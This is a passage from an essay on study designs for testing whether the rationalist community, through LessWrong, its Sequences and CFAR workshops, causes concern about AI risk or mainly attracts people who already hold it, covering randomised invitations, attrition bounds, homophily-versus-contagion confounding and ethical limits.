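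None of these experiments used people who had chosen to read a million words about rationality. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want the public to demand regulation, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the theme least likely to mobilise them. They suggest that people in the AI safety community are unusual in being able to engage with warnings of death. If so, a trial on the general public would underestimate how much the same arguments affect LessWrong's typical readers. A researcher would do better to recruit from, say, student programming and philosophy clubs.

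### Random invitations

A researcher can't make people attend a workshop, but she can choose at random whom to invite. Suppose 50% of the invited people attend, along with 10% of the uninvited, who hear about the workshop some other way. A year later, the invited group's average estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe is 4 percentage points higher than the uninvited group's. The invitation changed whether people attended in 40% of cases, so attending must have raised those people's estimates by an average of 4/0.4, or 10 points.

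She gets this figure by comparing everyone she invited, including the people who never came, with everyone she didn't invite. It therefore doesn't matter that keener people are more likely to accept.

The calculation requires that the invitation affect belief only by getting people to attend. If the invitation also mentions AI, or recommends LessWrong to people who can't come, it might raise every invited person's estimate by one point. Attendance would then account for only 3 of the 4 points, and its real effect would be 7.5 points. The calculation also requires that the invitation put off nobody who would otherwise have come.

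Even a correct answer applies only to people who would attend if invited but not otherwise. Enthusiasts who would have come anyway might react differently, and they probably resemble LessWrong's regular readers more closely. Because the invitation changes attendance for only 40% of people, the study also needs about six times as many participants (1/0.4²) as a trial where everyone follows their assignment.

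Inviting people to a normal workshop tests the combined effect of everything that happens there, including the lessons, the conversations about AI and the new friends. It could show that selection doesn't explain all of the worry about AI, but not which part of the workshop caused the rest.

### Applicants near the cut-off

Researchers could also compare applicants just above a workshop's admission mark with those just below it, as with the near misses of the 2011 minicamp. If those who got in are more worried about AI a year later, the workshop is a likely cause. The study requires no extra rejections, because the organisers would reject some applicants anyway.

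With 50 people on each side, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 0.56 standard deviations or more, so CFAR would have to combine many workshops. The method also fails if interviewers raise the scores of applicants they want to admit. After December 2016 CFAR was looking for people who cared about AI safety, and an interviewer might have given such a person an extra point or two. Rejected applicants can also read the Sequences on their own, which would make the workshop's effect look smaller than it was.

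### Following people from before they start

Even without random or nearly random assignment, a researcher can survey a large group of people before any of them has encountered the rationalists, then follow them over time. She might survey 10,000 first-year mathematics and computing students and question them again every year. If 2% of them started reading LessWrong, she would know the earlier opinions of 200 readers and could compare those readers with thousands of similar students.

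A researcher needs at least two surveys of each student from before the student first visits LessWrong. If future readers' worry about AI was already rising faster than their classmates', reading the site can't have caused that part of the rise. But a single event could still lead a student to start both reading and worrying. For example, a new friend might send her a link to LessWrong and talk to her about AI in the same week.

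People also drop out of long studies. In CFAR's 2015 study, 61 of 196 participants didn't answer the second survey. Suppose it had asked whether they believed in AI risk, and 54 of the 135 who replied (40%) had said yes. The true share would be 28% if none of the missing 61 believed in it, and 59% if all of them did. That gap is 31 points because 31% of the participants are missing, and it would be the same however the others answered. If two groups each lost that many, the difference between them could fall anywhere in a 62-point range.

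The extremes are unlikely, and researchers can narrow the range. Keys reasoned that people who replied only after several reminders were probably similar to those who never replied. Continuing the trend from early to late replies reduced the average improvement only slightly, from 0.54 standard deviations to 0.51. That is less reassuring for opinions about AI, because someone who has decided that CFAR is wrong about AI has a particular reason to ignore its emails. Following up persistently works better. CFAR got an 88% reply rate that way, which would reduce the uncertainty to about 12 percentage points. CFAR also surveyed two friends of each participant, who could provide some information about participants who stop replying.

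### Beliefs that should not change, and routes of arrival

Negative controls need only a few extra questions. The best ones would be opinions that the founders hold and readers often encounter, but that good reasoning could not favour, such as a taste in novels. If readers came to share Yudkowsky's taste in fiction over the years, they would be copying him in at least one respect.

Readers who copy a writer's taste in books might still judge his arguments about AI on their merits. A negative control can therefore show that readers copy him, but not how much of their worry about AI comes from copying. Readers may also have come to the site because they already shared his taste, so the researcher should ask about it before they start reading.

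Negative controls, such as the beliefs in falsehoods unrelated to AI that Hoes and Gilardi included among their 19 outcomes, would also strengthen the four-group trial. If a reasoning course made people more worried about AI and also more likely to believe such falsehoods, it would have made them more gullible rather than more rational.

Comparing people by how they found LessWrong is the weakest of these designs, though it needs no new participants. If selection at entry explains concern about AI, the gap in concern between people from transhumanist circles and fans of the Harry Potter novel should appear even among those who have read little of the site. If the site changes minds, the gap should shrink as they read more, but it could also shrink because unconvinced fans left. The two groups also differ in when they joined, because the fans arrived later.

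People who found LessWrong through a school class would be the best group to study, because students mostly take a class for reasons unrelated to AI, but hardly anyone has found LessWrong that way.

### Why friendship data is not enough

Yearly records of LessWrong users' friendships and views on AI may not show whether worry about AI spreads from friend to friend. In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) proved that such data can't in general separate influence from the tendency of similar people to become friends.

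In their example, Ian's parents ask whether he would jump off a bridge if his friend Joey did. He might say yes because Joey inspires him, because both boys love thrills and met through a shared fondness for roller coasters, or because the bridge is collapsing.

Suppose Ruth is worried about AI in 2015, and her friend Sam becomes worried in 2016. They became friends because they both like speculative arguments, a taste that no survey has recorded. Ruth's worry is a sign that she has this taste, and their friendship is a sign that Sam shares it, so he was always likely to start worrying. Her opinion in 2015 therefore helps predict his in 2016 even if she has never mentioned AI to him. Controlling for Sam's own earlier opinion doesn't solve the problem, because that opinion is only an imperfect sign of his tastes. An event such as the release of ChatGPT could also alarm two friends at once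 without either influencing the other.

Some researchers have tried to get around this with one-sided friendships. If Sam names Ruth as a friend but she doesn't name him, she should influence him more than he influences her, whereas a shared taste should seemingly work equally in both directions. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network of 400 people in which nobody influenced anybody, but people befriended others like themselves and preferred to name friends with middling traits. In about 77% of 5,000 runs, the named friend still appeared to have the stronger influence. So finding the same pattern between LessWrong's readers and the famous members they admire would prove little.

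Copying can also look like the effect of a personal trait. In another simulation, people had one of two fixed traits, mostly befriended their own kind, and started with opinions assigned by coin flip. As they repeatedly copied their friends, the trait came to predict a person's opinion without influencing it. In the run that Shalizi and Thomas show, the link later reversed. In the same way, programmers could come to worry about AI more than other people just because they befriend and copy one another. A survey would then make it look as if something about programmers inclined them to worry.

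The most direct way to separate the explanations is to measure every trait that affects both friendship and belief, but Shalizi and Thomas call this utopian. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion, adding that the necessary data is very expensive and that existing network data is highly unlikely to include it. Randomly assigning people to discussion groups would therefore be more useful than a complete map of the community's friendships.

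### What someone could do now

The public file of answers to LessWrong's 2011 survey covers about 930 people and leaves out the 160 who asked for privacy. It includes roughly 257 people who had followed Yudkowsky since Overcoming Bias and 167 who came through the Harry Potter novel, assuming the same share of each group asked for privacy. A researcher comparing these groups could reliably detect a gap of about ten percentage points in the share naming AI as the most likely catastrophe, but probably not a smaller one.

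The same file includes beliefs about many worlds, aliens and global warming. She could check whether reading the Sequences is more strongly associated with worry about AI than with these other beliefs, and report the size of each relationship, which the 2011 commenter didn't do. She should write down her predictions before opening the file, to guard against flukes.

If the survey's organiser agreed, researchers could use the identifying phrases for a better study, comparing how estimates changed among people who read more of the Sequences and people who didn't. Suppose 30 of the 140 repeat respondents in 2024 had gone from glancing at the Sequences to reading nearly all of them, and the other 110 had read nothing more. The comparison could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.6 standard deviations. Linking every year's answers would give larger groups, but everyone in them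 would already have found LessWrong by their first survey.

The next survey could also include a small experiment, in which the organiser reminds half of the respondents of Yudkowsky's estimate before asking for theirs. If the reminder moved their answers toward his, some of them would be deferring to him, or at least reporting what they thought he would approve of. If it didn't, that would be weaker evidence, since most of them already know what he thinks. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a similar experiment on 42 people from a LessWrong Telegram channel. About half of them imagined an AI crisis between the United States and China before estimating how likely the two countries were to cooperate. An experiment with groups of 21 can reliably detect only very large effects, of almost 0.9 standard deviations. If LessWrong's 2024 survey had divided its 279 respondents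 the same way, it could have detected an effect of about a third of a standard deviation.

### Practical and ethical limits

People who have never heard the arguments are getting hard to find. Only one of the 89 people in the Harvard study had heard nothing about them, although people who choose to attend such a talk are not typical. Researchers could still recruit people who have only seen headlines, since newspapers usually report the conclusion without the argument. They could also recruit experts, since many of those Field surveyed knew little about AI safety research.

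But a trial on people who already know about AI risk would measure the effect of hearing more about it. It wouldn't show how the Sequences affected someone who read them in 2009 and had never taken the idea seriously. A trial on such readers is no longer possible, so evidence about them will have to come from old surveys and posts.

Telling volunteers that a reasoning course is part of a study of AI would attract people who care about AI and reveal the purpose to everyone else, so the researcher would have to conceal it until the end and then explain. She would also be trying to make some participants believe that they and their families may die. If she thinks the danger is small, she is frightening them for nothing, and if she thinks it is large, she is keeping a warning from the control group. She could limit the harm by giving everyone both sides of the argument after the last survey,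 but she would then have no control group to follow.

Friendships and careers take years to form, so a year-long trial would miss much of any effect the community has. Researchers also cannot randomly assign people to move to Berkeley.

CFAR has the participants and the experience to run the trial, but critics would doubt a favourable result from an organisation with a mission to help with AI safety. Rationalists would also doubt an unfavourable result from a known opponent. The two sides could design the trial together and agree on the course, the arguments and what each result would mean before anyone enrols.
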